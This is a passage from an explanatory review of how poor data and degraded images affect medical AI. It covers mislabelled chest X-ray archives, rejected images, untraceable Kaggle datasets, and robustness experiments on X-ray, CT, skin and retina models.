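Clerical faults were far more common than unreadable images. The files listed the wrong view for 1,054 images, such as frontal for a side view, and no view for another 15,769 (4.2%). In 421 reports, the patient's sex conflicted with other reports under the same patient number, which suggests that they were filed under the wrong patient. This check cannot detect a mix-up between patients of the same sex, so the true number is probably higher. An X-ray paired with another patient's report can give a model a wrong label, which checks of image quality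 will not find. Zhu and colleagues looked at five recent papers that had trained models on the collection, and none mentioned any of these faults.

Other audits of chest X-rays report much higher rates, partly because they apply a stricter standard. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the American and European guidelines. The lungs should appear mid-grey, with their tops and lower corners inside the frame. The spine should be centred between the collarbones, and the arms and shoulder blades should not overlap the lungs. An X-ray can fail one of these criteria and still be readable.

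*Call to Action* examined portable bedside X-rays. *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings* covers COVID-19 patients from spring 2020. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* describes a German test of chest X-ray software in which the researchers rated the images before using them.

| Audit | X-rays | What counted as poor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
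| Zhu and colleagues | 75,216 from an archive | Unreadable, would need retaking | 0.03% |
| *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* | 499, all taken from behind | "Poor" or "very poor" on a five-point scale | 0% |
| *Call to Action* | 500 portable | "Problematic", for example rotated, cut off or obscured | 46% |
| *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings* | 100 from COVID-19 patients | Any technical fault | 96% |

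Posture probably explains much of the difference between the German images and the last two rows. All the German patients had an X-ray with the beam entering from behind, which usually requires the patient to stand. Only 1.2% of those images were rated as low as "appropriate", the middle grade. Of the 100 COVID-19 patients, 91 were sitting or lying down with the beam entering from the front. Eighty of their X-rays showed a rotated chest and 52 were over- or under-exposed. In 41, the patient had not breathed in deeply enough, which hid the lower part of the lungs.

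*Call to Action* comes closest to measuring the consequences. For 168 of its 231 problematic X-rays, the researchers could compare the image with another of the same patient taken within a week. They judged that a technical fault had hampered the detection of disease in 43.5% of the 168, or about 73 images. That is at least about 15% of the 500 portable X-rays in the sample. The night shift produced 48% of the problematic images, but it may also have taken more X-rays, so this figure alone does not show that night staff did worse.

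### Failed images that never reach the archive

A radiographer sees a digital X-ray within seconds of taking it and can reject it and try again. *AAPM task group report 305* (Little, Reiser and colleagues, 2023), guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, reports that rejected images do not go to the hospital's image archive and that on some manufacturers' machines nobody can retrieve them. The radiologist who reads the final image does not know how many attempts came before it. At some hospitals, supervisors or IT staff also delete images from the archive, and these deletions are unlikely to appear in the rejection statistics.

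Atkinson, Neep and Starkey (2019), in *Reject rate analysis in digital radiography*, counted rejected images in two X-ray rooms of an emergency department in Queensland. Software logged every image, and radiographers had to choose a reason for each rejection before taking the next image. They rejected 8,578 of 90,298 images, about 9%. They attributed 49% of the rejections to positioning, 21% to cut-off anatomy, and about 5% each to patient movement and underexposure.

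Rejection rates varied by radiographer and by type of image. The 20 radiographers who took the most images each rejected between 5% and 17% of them. The rate was 5% for chest X-rays taken from behind against a fixed detector and 17% for those taken from the front with a movable detector, the usual method for people who cannot stand. For one side view of the hip, it reached 38%. The authors attributed these differences to the difficulty of positioning the patient and the detector. They left out images from the department's mobile X-ray machine, which is usually used for patients too ill to move, so the rate for the whole department may have been higher.

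Radiography departments normally reject several percent of the images they take. Bantas, Sweeney and Mdletshe (2023), in *Digital radiography reject analysis*, found reject rates of 7.9% and 5.9% in two New Zealand departments, from more than 76,000 images. The *ACPSEM position paper*, from the Australasian professional body for medical physicists, gives 8%, plus or minus 2 percentage points, as an appropriate rate for a typical service.

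Little and colleagues cite a study in which 93.1% of rejected chest X-rays and 77.9% of rejected bone and joint X-rays contained enough information for a diagnosis. The Queensland radiographers rejected 2,852 of 39,185 chest images, or 7.3%. If about 7% of those were unreadable, as in that study, then about 0.5% of all the chest images taken were unreadable, some 17 times the rate that Zhu and colleagues found in the Boston archive. This is only a rough estimate of how many unreadable images are missing from an archive, because it combines hospitals in different countries with different standards.

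Whether the gap harms a model depends on where the model runs. Software that reads only X-rays a radiographer has accepted will receive images much like those in the archive, but software that runs on the X-ray machine itself will also receive images the radiographer goes on to reject, and its developers had almost none of these to train or test it on. A phone app for skin infections has the same problem if its developers trained it on an archive that, like the burn unit's, leaves out blurred pictures. Patients whom nobody managed to image are absent from both the archive and the rejection log.

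### ECGs and vital signs

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the limbs and chest. If a nurse swaps two of them, the tracing can be misleading but free of noise, so a filter that checks only for noise would accept it. *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG* explains that exchanging the right and left arm electrodes turns parts of the tracing upside down in a way that suggests damage to the side wall of the heart.

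According to published rates collected in the same paper, staff swapped limb electrodes in 0.8% of standard ECGs and in 7.5% of recordings from Holter monitors, which patients wear for a day or more. The paper also gives swap rates of 0.4% in ordinary clinical settings and 4% in intensive care. A case report, *An interesting electrocardiogram caused by lead reversal*, gives the same 0.4% and 4%, so the two papers may well rely on one original study. Neither figure comes from an emergency department, where conditions probably fall between those of a clinic and an intensive care unit.

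Confirming that ECG leads were swapped takes a second recording. In *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, Ramadurai, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) screened 1,000 ECGs over two months at a hospital in Chennai and had staff repeat the suspicious ones under supervision. This is more reliable than judging from the tracing alone, but it gives only a minimum count because nobody repeated the ECGs that looked normal.

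Evidence on vital signs and CT scans in emergency care is weaker. In the review by Tan and Mills, data problems were the main challenge reported in 6 of 24 studies of AI in emergency departments. This count reflects how often researchers reported data problems, and it gives little indication of how many blood pressures are missing or how many scans are blurred.

### Wrong labels

Audits of diagnosis codes are the easiest to interpret because a reviewer can check each code against the chart. In the audits described earlier, about a third of the rated codes in Tasmania and a sixth of the embolism codes in Calgary failed this check.

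Developers usually take the labels for chest X-rays from radiologists' written reports. Two programs, CheXpert and NegBio, did this for the Boston collection. For each finding, such as an enlarged heart, a program records 1 if the report describes it as present, 0 if the report rules it out, −1 if the wording is ambiguous, and a blank if the report does not mention it. Zhu and colleagues found a clear statement about heart size in only 137,424 of the 227,827 reports, about 60%. Anyone who trains a model on the remaining 40% has to decide what a blank means, because the radiologist may have seen a normal heart and not written it down, or may have been looking for something else.

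The clear statements can be wrong too. Zhu and colleagues showed four radiologists 40 frontal X-rays, each with sentences from a report, and asked whether they agreed with each sentence. Two radiologists judged each X-ray, without knowing which sentences came from the original report and which from software. For 16 of the X-rays, the statement about heart size came from the original report. The radiologists rejected that statement in four of their 32 judgements.

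That is a rate of 12.5%, but with so few judgements the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 29%. It is also a rate of disagreement with the original radiologist, who may sometimes have been right. Three of the four judges had no more than five years' experience. When two of them judged the same statement about heart size, original or generated, they disagreed 47.5% of the time, mostly over how severe the enlargement was.

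A second check in the same paper looks more reassuring. Software measured the width of the heart relative to the chest on 19,144 X-rays, and the result matched the report's classification of normal or enlarged in 95.2% of them. But the researchers left out hearts reported as borderline, where a label is most likely to be wrong, and took the cut-off between normal and enlarged from the same collection.

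### Datasets of unknown origin

All these audits were possible because someone could trace the records to a hospital. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two tables of patient data, one on stroke and one on diabetes, that nobody could trace to a hospital. Both are on Kaggle, a site where anyone can upload data for others to practise on. The researchers chose these datasets because many published clinical models use them.

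Researchers judged two datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes against nine items from the TRIPOD+AI checklist that concern where data came from. Both scored 0 out of 9, with no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, according to QUT (2026), the Queensland university where the lead author works. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the researchers also found thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Real hospital records have many gaps, so a nearly complete table is suspicious.

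Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models on the two datasets. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, a news report for Australian doctors, adds that the studies came from 32 countries and that another 11 models had become computer or phone tools, two of which were still online. Two-thirds of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles.

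Several papers named a source for the stroke data, but they gave different ones, including clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and the consultancy McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, one of the study's authors, told Retraction Watch that most of these researchers were "clearly lying". The corresponding author of one criticised paper defended the data by citing 25 other articles that had used it, but this shows only that the dataset is popular. The journal later retracted the paper.

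Kaggle's spokesperson gave a better defence, saying that artificial data are legitimate for testing software and that these datasets were never meant as evidence for medical decisions. That is reasonable up to a point, since programmers can practise on invented patients without hurting anyone. The resulting model becomes dangerous when somebody recommends it for real patients.

Gibson and colleagues showed that nobody could verify the data's authenticity, not that anyone had fabricated it. Their count of 125 is also not an estimate of the share of medical models that use untraceable data, because they started from two datasets already known to be popular. They have begun a follow-up study to estimate that share.

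Gibson and Barnett also found a set of photographs on Kaggle that supposedly showed 1,024 different stroke patients. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause. Because Bell's palsy looks like a stroke, these label errors are of the most harmful kind. Other photographs showed children and film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the set to train a stroke detector meant for rapid clinical use. Kaggle deleted the set in July 2026 for breaking copyright rules, not for its wrong labels, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

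Even a public dataset with no known faults creates a risk if too many groups rely on it. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, found that 60 had used the same 400 cases or a direct copy of them. Any error in those cases would affect all 60 studies, so agreement among them would not expose it.

### Poor for a reader, poor for a model

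In nearly all these audits, a person judged whether a record was good enough for another person to use, and a model may respond differently to the same record. Radiologists could still use 93% of the rejected chest X-rays in the study that Little and colleagues cite, but nobody ran a classifier on those images, so its accuracy on them is unknown. It may have classified them correctly, or the slight rotation that a radiologist easily allows for may have changed its output.

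Records that pass every check of image quality can still produce wrong results. The side views that the Boston files list as frontal are sharp, and any doctor would notice the mistake at once. But software that measures the heart against the width of the chest would still calculate a ratio from a side view, and the result would be meaningless. To measure how many diagnoses a model gets wrong because of poor records, researchers have to run it on those records, ideally alongside good recordings of the same patients.

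## Experiments that degrade images on purpose

A good and a bad image of the same patient are hard to find together, because staff usually discard the bad one. Researchers can get around this by degrading good images on a computer. They measure a trained model's accuracy on test images with known diagnoses, then alter every image by a known amount, for example by blurring it slightly, and measure again. The patients, labels and share of sick people stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the alteration. A comparison between two hospitals cannot isolate the cause like this.

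Medical researchers copied this design from work on everyday photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, degraded a standard set of photographs in 15 ways. The design is a form of stress test, a test on inputs deliberately altered or chosen to be difficult.

### A wrist X-ray model

The scaphoid is a small bone on the thumb side of the wrist, and a fracture in it may show only as a faint line. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used 640 X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital group, 295 of them of broken scaphoids, to test a network that detects such fractures. They ran the network on the unaltered test set and on 43 altered versions of it. In every version, software first cropped each image to the scaphoid and resized it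 to 240 by 240 pixels.

The table shows a selection. The numbers of missed fractures and false alarms follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Version of the X-rays | Accuracy | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345 normal bones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Moderate blur | 80.8% | 22 | 101 |
| Heaviest blur | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
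| Heaviest grey noise | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| JPEG compression, strength 70 | 86.1% | 54 | 35 |
| JPEG compression, strength 90 | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Mildest contrast enhancement | 88.8% | 50 | 22 |
| Strongest contrast enhancement | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |
| Best screenshot | 86.3% | 41 | 47 |
| Worst screenshot | 78.1% | 35 | 105 |

Slight alterations had little effect on accuracy. The lightest blur left it at 90.3%, and a different way of converting the pixel values lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. For JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail, the paper's discussion gives higher accuracy than its results table. The discussion gives 90% after 70% compression and more than 81% after 90% compression, but the table gives 86.1% and 76.6%.

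Heavy blur caused mostly false alarms. Moderate blur quadrupled false alarms and slightly reduced the number of missed fractures, even though blur wipes out thin lines and might be expected to hide fractures. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to lost edges and textures but do not explain why blur caused mostly false alarms. One plausible reason, which the paper does not test, is that the network had learned to treat a crisp, unbroken bone edge as evidence of health. Blur removes that edge from every image, so healthy bones would score like broken ones.

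Contrast enhancement had the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues used a common method that divides an image into tiles and stretches the contrast within each. At the strongest setting, sensitivity fell from 91% to 54%, while false alarms dropped from 25 to 11. The researchers think the method obscures the contrast along the fracture line. If it also makes ordinary bone texture stand out, a real fracture is no longer distinctive. The network had also never trained on enhanced images. People use this method to make X-rays easier to read, so an image that looks better to a radiologist can be worse for a model. Lin and colleagues advise developers to train on enhanced images wherever the hospital's viewing software applies the enhancement.

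The paper reports no AUC, but the bell-curve model from the statistics section gives a rough estimate of how much of each loss a new threshold could recover. If the scores of broken and healthy bones follow bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would give about 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity under the strongest contrast enhancement, instead of 54% and 97%. That recovers about half of the lost accuracy. Under the heaviest blur, the best balance would be about 74% for both, which is barely an improvement, because blur destroyed information that no threshold can restore. To use a separate threshold for enhanced images, a hospital would have to know which images were enhanced.

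In this test, where 46% of the patients had a fracture, the positive predictive value fell from 91% on unaltered images to 65% under the heaviest blur. In a clinic where 10% of patients have a fracture, it would fall from 58% to 20%.

Lin and colleagues also scored how closely each altered image resembled its original, using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. When they pooled all the alterations except contrast enhancement, accuracy rose with similarity in a nearly straight line. Individual alterations fit this trend less well. The heaviest blur had a similarity of 0.87 and an accuracy of 72.0%, while the heaviest colour noise had a lower similarity, 0.79, and a higher accuracy, 82.2%. Grey noise also reduced accuracy more than colour noise with the same similarity, probably because grey noise repeats one error in all three colour channels, whereas colour noise puts a separate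 error in each, and a network that combines the channels averages some of it away. Calculating the score requires a clean original, which nobody has for a picture that was poor from the start.

The screenshots are the most realistic part of the study, because emergency department staff who cannot open the original file may share a picture of the screen instead. The researchers opened the X-rays in two viewing programs and captured the display. With one program, accuracy was 86.3% for screenshots of 900 by 1,050 pixels and 82.8% for those of 550 by 780. With the other, it was 78.1% for screenshots 600 pixels wide. Shrinking the X-rays to that width without a screenshot gave 81.7%, so the viewing program probably also degraded the images. The researchers suggest zooming in on the bone before taking the screenshot. Phone photographs of X-rays add other faults, such as glare and tilt.

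### Slice thickness and noise in CT

Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a similar experiment on chest CT scans. The model looked for nodules, small spots in the lung that can be early cancers. The test used 21 scans from a public collection, containing 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked.

The model found 57 nodules on the original scans, a sensitivity of 45.2%. Soliman then simulated thicker slices by averaging neighbouring ones. With 5 mm slices the model found only 33 nodules (26.2%), and it did worst in this condition at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It found 52 with nominal 3 mm slices, which were actually spaced 2.5 mm apart. Adding random noise to simulate a lower radiation dose made little difference, and the model found 52 and 53 nodules at the two noise levels. A change of four or five nodules could easily be chance in such a small sample.

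Soliman's explanation is that random noise leaves a nodule's average brightness unchanged, whereas averaging slices mixes the nodule with the air around it. If a nodule 3 mm thick lies entirely inside a 5 mm slice, it fills 60% of the slice's depth, so its contrast with the lung falls to about 60% of its original value.

The amount of noise Soliman tested is unclear because the paper labels the dose conditions inconsistently. The abstract describes reductions of 25% and 50%, while the methods and the results table describe 25% and 50% *of* the original dose. By the paper's formula, reducing the dose to 25% doubles the noise, but reducing it by 25% raises the noise by only about 15%. Most of the text is consistent with doses of 25% and 50% of the original.

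The low baseline is a more serious weakness. Soliman treats 45.2% as a typical drop on outside data. But the model's developers trained it on LUNA16, a set of scans drawn from the same public collection, so some of the 21 test scans may have been in its training data. A model that misses more than half the nodules on such scans may have received its input in the wrong format. On one scan it found none of ten nodules under any condition. Soliman also reports no false alarms. The result on thick slices is plausible, but the effect may differ in size for a model that works properly.

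### An upside-down hand

Bone-age software estimates how mature a child's skeleton is from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors recognise growth disorders. In 2017 the company 16Bit won the Radiological Society of North America's contest for such models. Researchers at the University of Maryland later stress-tested the winning model. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) covers their conference talk.

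In external validation, the model's error on 1,202 hand X-rays from a collection it had never processed was not significantly different from its error on 1,425 images from the contest. The researchers then rotated and flipped the images, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, inverted black and white, or added the small marker that radiographers use to show left or right. Every kind of alteration except the marker significantly increased the error. Turning images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and lowered the average predicted age from 135 to 98 months.

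Turning an image upside down destroys no information, since anyone can turn it back. The model failed only because it had too little training on such images, and software that rotates each hand upright would fix the problem. The presenter, Samantha Santomartino, agreed in response to a question from a 16Bit representative that some of the alterations were extreme, but said that rotated images are not uncommon in practice and that milder alterations also caused errors.

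In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) say their findings apply only to this model. They tested it as it was in December 2021, and it is no longer freely available. They recommend image quality control and a doctor's oversight for such software.

Later work suggests that training on altered images helps. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a bone-age network whose developers altered the images during training. The network's average error was 5.6 months on validation images with the same kinds of alteration, compared with the 6.8 months the paper cites for the earlier winning model. But testing on the alterations used in training gives little evidence of how the network would handle faults the developers did not anticipate. Lin and colleagues consider it impractical to add every possible kind of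 noise to a training set.

### Equal scores, different weaknesses

All three experiments tested a single network, and another network with the same accuracy may fail differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this in 2020 in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that start the process. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on corrupted ones. Scores also varied among networks that grade diabetic eye disease when they were tested on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data. Developers could not have identified the sturdier copies from the ordinary test scores.

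*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in large pretrained models adapted to medical tasks. The benchmark altered images in 40 ways, 28 of them specific to a type of medical image, such as metal streaks in CT. One task was to outline a skin lesion, scored by overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers retrained all of one model's parameters, it scored 0.944 on clean images and lost an average of 0.029 under general faults such as noise and blur. When they used LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, the model scored 0.921 on clean images but lost 0.106 under the same faults. Comparing the two methods only on clean images would miss LoRA's much larger loss on degraded ones.

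Across all the segmentation tasks, models adapted with LoRA lost almost twice as much performance as fully retrained ones. Nine of the 15 most harmful alterations were specific to medical images, so a benchmark designed for everyday photographs would miss many of the worst faults.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. Doctors can use one model for many tasks without training a separate classifier for each. Tests that corrupt the images have given widely different results on how fragile these models are.

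*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 40 models and 24,894 question-answer pairs about medical images. Three radiologists set the severity of each alteration so that diagnostic features remained intact at the milder level and diagnosis was difficult but still possible at the stronger one. They also removed images in which the alteration had erased the answer. Choosing severity this way is better than applying an arbitrary amount of blur, because a wrong answer then reflects the model's weakness more than missing information.

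Averaged over both levels of degradation, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on how the paper groups the questions, although the paper describes severe weakness and a sharp fall between the milder and the stronger level. Image artefacts reduced accuracy by about 5 points, motion by about 4, and changes in brightness or contrast by about 2. Many models had little accuracy to lose, since the average model was right on only about 40% of the clean images when the paper weighted six clinical skills equally.

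Their finding about confidence is more worrying. As the images got worse, accuracy fell without a matching fall in confidence, which they measured as agreement among a model's ten answers to the same question. This measure is crude, since a model that repeated one wrong guess ten times would count as fully confident. Still, a doctor who asks such a model twice and gets the same answer learns little about whether the image was good enough.

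Cui and colleagues report much larger losses for some models. On 500 medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.0% with clean images and lost 36.1 points with altered ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, and Google's medical model MedGemma lost 3.1 points. The paper also reports a loss of about 8 points from the most harmful alterations in this task, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 36.1 unless the 8-point figure excludes Gemini, so the result is hard to interpret. When asked to draw a box around a finding, MedGemma, fine-tuned with LoRA, fell from 65.4% to 22.3%.

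A model that is mostly guessing will look robust, because damaging the images cannot make it much worse, so its accuracy on clean images matters too. An earlier benchmark, *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025), tested models that match images to written labels, using seven alterations at five levels of severity. On one set of clean blood-cell images, four untuned models named the right cell type in only 9% to 18% of cases. The general-purpose model CLIP scored 17.8% on clean images and 18.4% on damaged ones.

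Imam and colleagues then tuned one of the models with LoRA on 10% of the clean training images, and its error fell in most of the comparisons. On damaged eye photographs, however, it did worse than untuned CLIP. On one set of clean chest X-rays, the tuned model made 30% as many errors as CLIP, but with random noise added it made 113% as many. LoRA looks helpful here and harmful in the work of Cui and colleagues mainly because Imam and colleagues compared it with no tuning, while Cui and colleagues compared it with more thorough retraining.

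Developers have since released successors to many of these models. The losses measured here may not apply to the newer models, but their scores on clean images still need to be checked first.

### How simulated faults differ from real ones

Most of these alterations use simple formulas. Lin and colleagues used a blur that spreads every point evenly in all directions, whereas a moving hand smears the picture along the direction of movement, and the fingers may move while the wrist stays still. Their paper lists motion blur and partly hidden bones among the conditions it did not test. Soliman acknowledges that adding noise to a finished CT image does not reproduce a real low-dose scan, in which the noise also depends on the scanner and on how its software builds the image.

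The amounts of degradation are also partly arbitrary. Cui and colleagues define five levels of severity by structural similarity, and the blur that lowered the wrist model's performance by 20 points would be only level 2 on that scale. The comparison is rough, because the similarity score depends on the image, but it shows that an alteration classed as "mild" in a benchmark can severely impair a model that depends on fine lines.

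Real faults also occur together. A patient in pain may hold the wrist at an angle and move during the exposure, and a hurried doctor may then send a colleague a screenshot of the result. Nearly all the experiments apply one alteration at a time. Their results cannot be added up, because a second fault might push a borderline image over the threshold or make no difference to an image that is already useless. The screenshots in the wrist study are one of the few exceptions. They combine lower resolution with the viewing program's processing, and one of them reduced performance more than lower resolution alone.

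How much accuracy a model would lose at a hospital depends on how often the fault occurs there, as well as on the loss measured in the experiment. If 5% of wrist X-rays had moderate blur and the rest were clean, the wrist model's overall accuracy would fall from 92.0% to about 91.5%. Hospital staff might never notice the drop, even though the error rate for patients with blurred images would have risen from 8% to 19%.

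That calculation assumes that blur is unrelated to how sick a patient is, as in the experiments, where every patient gets the same amount. In the Manhattan eye-camera audit, the patients with the worst sight were the most likely to have a poor picture. If sick patients get most of the bad images, the model's errors will also concentrate among them, and an experiment that blurs everyone's picture equally will underestimate the harm.

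## Real recordings of good and poor quality compared

To study real faults instead of simulated ones, some researchers make one good and one poor recording of the same patient, so that the diagnosis stays the same. Others sort archived images into good and poor and score the model on each group. Sorting takes less work, but the good and poor images then come from different patients, who may also differ in how ill they are.

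### The same patient recorded twice

Doctors who want a quick second opinion often photograph an X-ray on a computer screen and send the picture to a colleague. The photograph can have glare, tilt and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera records a screen's grid of pixels. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, tested eight chest X-ray models on such photographs without further training. Different teams had built the models for a public contest. A physician photographed 668 X-rays of 500 patients on an ordinary monitor, taking at most five seconds for each to imitate a busy ward.

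The average AUC fell from 0.871 on the digital originals to 0.855 on the photographs. The loss was 0.013 for an enlarged heart and 0.003 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

The researchers also compared the models with three radiologists, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives into one score (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models averaged 0.570 on the originals and 0.534 on the photographs. The radiologists, who read only the originals, scored 0.568. On photographs, three of the eight models did significantly worse than the radiologists. Seven did worse at detecting fluid around the lungs, but the photographs were only part of the cause, because the models already did worse than the radiologists on that finding with the originals.

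Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, found a much larger loss. They trained a standard model on the Boston chest X-ray collection and tested it on photographs of X-rays from Boston and from a Stanford collection. They then retrained it on digital X-rays that software had altered, a method that required only 175 real photographs. They call this recalibration, but it changes how the model ranks patients rather than adjusting its probabilities. The table gives their average AUCs over six findings.

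| Test X-rays | Digital originals | Photographs, standard model | Photographs, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, average of eight models | 0.871 | 0.855 | Not tested |
| Kuo and colleagues, Boston | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Kuo and colleagues, Stanford | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Kuo and colleagues, Stanford, photographs by nine trainee doctors | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Adaptation recovered about four-fifths of the loss in each of Kuo's tests. The paper's text gives an AUC of 0.75 for the Stanford originals, which would make the recovery complete, but the six AUCs in its results table average 0.77. Fine-tuning the standard model on photographs recovered less, reaching 0.71 on the Stanford X-rays. A model trained only on photographs reached 0.59, worse than no adaptation, probably because it had fewer than 2,000 training photographs.

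One physician also photographed the same 202 X-rays with ten combinations of phone and monitor. The researchers measured how well a model's ten outputs for each X-ray agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The 95% confidence interval was 0.39 to 0.77 for the standard model and 0.85 to 0.93 for the adapted one. With the standard model, a patient's result could therefore depend on the phone and monitor used.

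The standard models lost 0.016 in one study and about 0.09 in the other. The reason is unclear because the studies used different models and different photographs. The contest entries may have been more robust, or their photographs may have been of better quality. Both teams photographed screens, and Kuo and colleagues say that adapting a model to X-ray film would require photographs of film.

Skin cancer models show a similar loss when the recording device changes. A dermatoscope is a lighted magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tested a commercially approved model on two pictures of each skin lesion, one taken through a dermatoscope and one ordinary close-up. The false-negative rate was 11.8% on the dermoscopic images and 39.5% on the close-ups. Close-ups are a different kind of picture as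 well as a less detailed one, but they are what patients and many family doctors can take.

*Assessment of image quality on the diagnostic performance of clinicians* (Oloruntoba, Asghari-Jafarabadi and colleagues, 2025) used only dermoscopic images, with three versions of each of 101 lesions. One version was low quality, one was high quality, and one was processed to imitate a smartphone's high dynamic range mode, which evens out bright and dark areas. On the high-quality images, 18 clinicians and a model were about equally good at separating malignant from benign lesions, but the clinicians did better than the model on the other two versions. The processed images made both the clinicians and the model less accurate, according to HCPLive's *Study Highlights Necessity of Image Quality for Deep Learning Model Diagnostic Success*. Contrast enhancement had also harmed the wrist fracture model.

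### Archives sorted by quality

The largest differences between good and poor images come from eye photography. An ultra-widefield camera captures most of the retina in one picture. Li, Guo and colleagues collected 40,562 such images from 21,689 people for *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data* (2020). Retina specialists judged 7,901 of them (19.5%) to be poor. They rated an image poor if more than a third of the retina was hidden, or if the blood vessels around the optic nerve or in the macula, the area of sharpest vision, could not be identified.

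The researchers trained a quality filter to reject poor images before the diagnostic model runs. It caught about 96% of the poor images and passed 97% to 99% of the good ones. They then ran three older disease models, all developed using only good images, on images from hospitals in Guangzhou and Inner Mongolia.

In *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models*, Oloruntoba, Vestergaard and colleagues (2022) sorted 569 dermoscopic images that Danish family doctors had taken with a phone attachment. They tested three skin cancer models that had the same design but were trained on different images.

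| Model | AUC on good images | AUC on poor images |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning or tears at the retina's edge, Inner Mongolia | 0.990 | 0.635 |
| Glaucoma damage, Guangzhou | 0.988 | 0.810 |
| Glaucoma damage, Inner Mongolia | 0.995 | 0.853 |
| Retinal deposits or leakage, Guangzhou | 0.967 | 0.808 |
| Retinal deposits or leakage, Inner Mongolia | 0.982 | 0.779 |
| Skin cancer, trained on 177,475 images from one type of camera | 0.886 | 0.742 |
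| Skin cancer, trained on 25,331 images from one type of camera | 0.864 | 0.735 |
| Skin cancer, trained on 25,331 images from mixed devices | 0.794 | 0.591 |

Poor image quality harmed the eye models mostly by making them miss disease. The sensitivity of the glaucoma model in Guangzhou fell from 98% on good images to 52% on poor ones, while its specificity fell only from 97% to 90%. The skin cancer figures for poor images are much less certain, and the last one has a confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.78. Oloruntoba and colleagues had also removed 31 images in which nobody could identify the clinical features, so their "poor" group excludes the worst images. Their 2025 study used images from the same Danish hospital and the same months, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

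Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepFundus*, built a filter for ordinary retina photographs that also identifies problems with position, lighting or sharpness. They used it to sort photographs from a community screening programme into good and poor, then ran a certified diagnostic system on both groups. The system's sensitivity for drusen, small deposits that can be an early sign of macular degeneration, was 85% on good photographs and 49% on poor ones. Accuracy hardly differed (93.8% and 91.4%), because most people have no drusen and specificity stayed near 98%.

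The effect of poor image quality on model performance depended on the disease. For diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels, only poor lighting and sharpness made a clear difference. The researchers suggest that the signs of this disease are larger than drusen and remain visible in many poor photographs.

### Poor pictures and sicker patients

Li and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the Manhattan eye-camera audit in Inner Mongolia, where 14.2% of poor-quality images showed thinning or tears at the retina's edge, compared with 5.9% of good ones. Retinal deposits or leakage appeared in 24.6% of poor-quality images and 7.2% of good ones. The researchers think that people with eye disease find it harder to fix their gaze on the camera's target.

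Disease can also block the view directly. Cataracts, bleeding inside the eye and a swollen cornea blur a photograph of the retina, and retaking it does not help. At one hospital, Liu and colleagues had doctors check separate photographs of the front of the eye to find out why 1,655 retina images were blurred. Cloudiness in the eye explained 514 of them (31%), and technical faults explained the rest.

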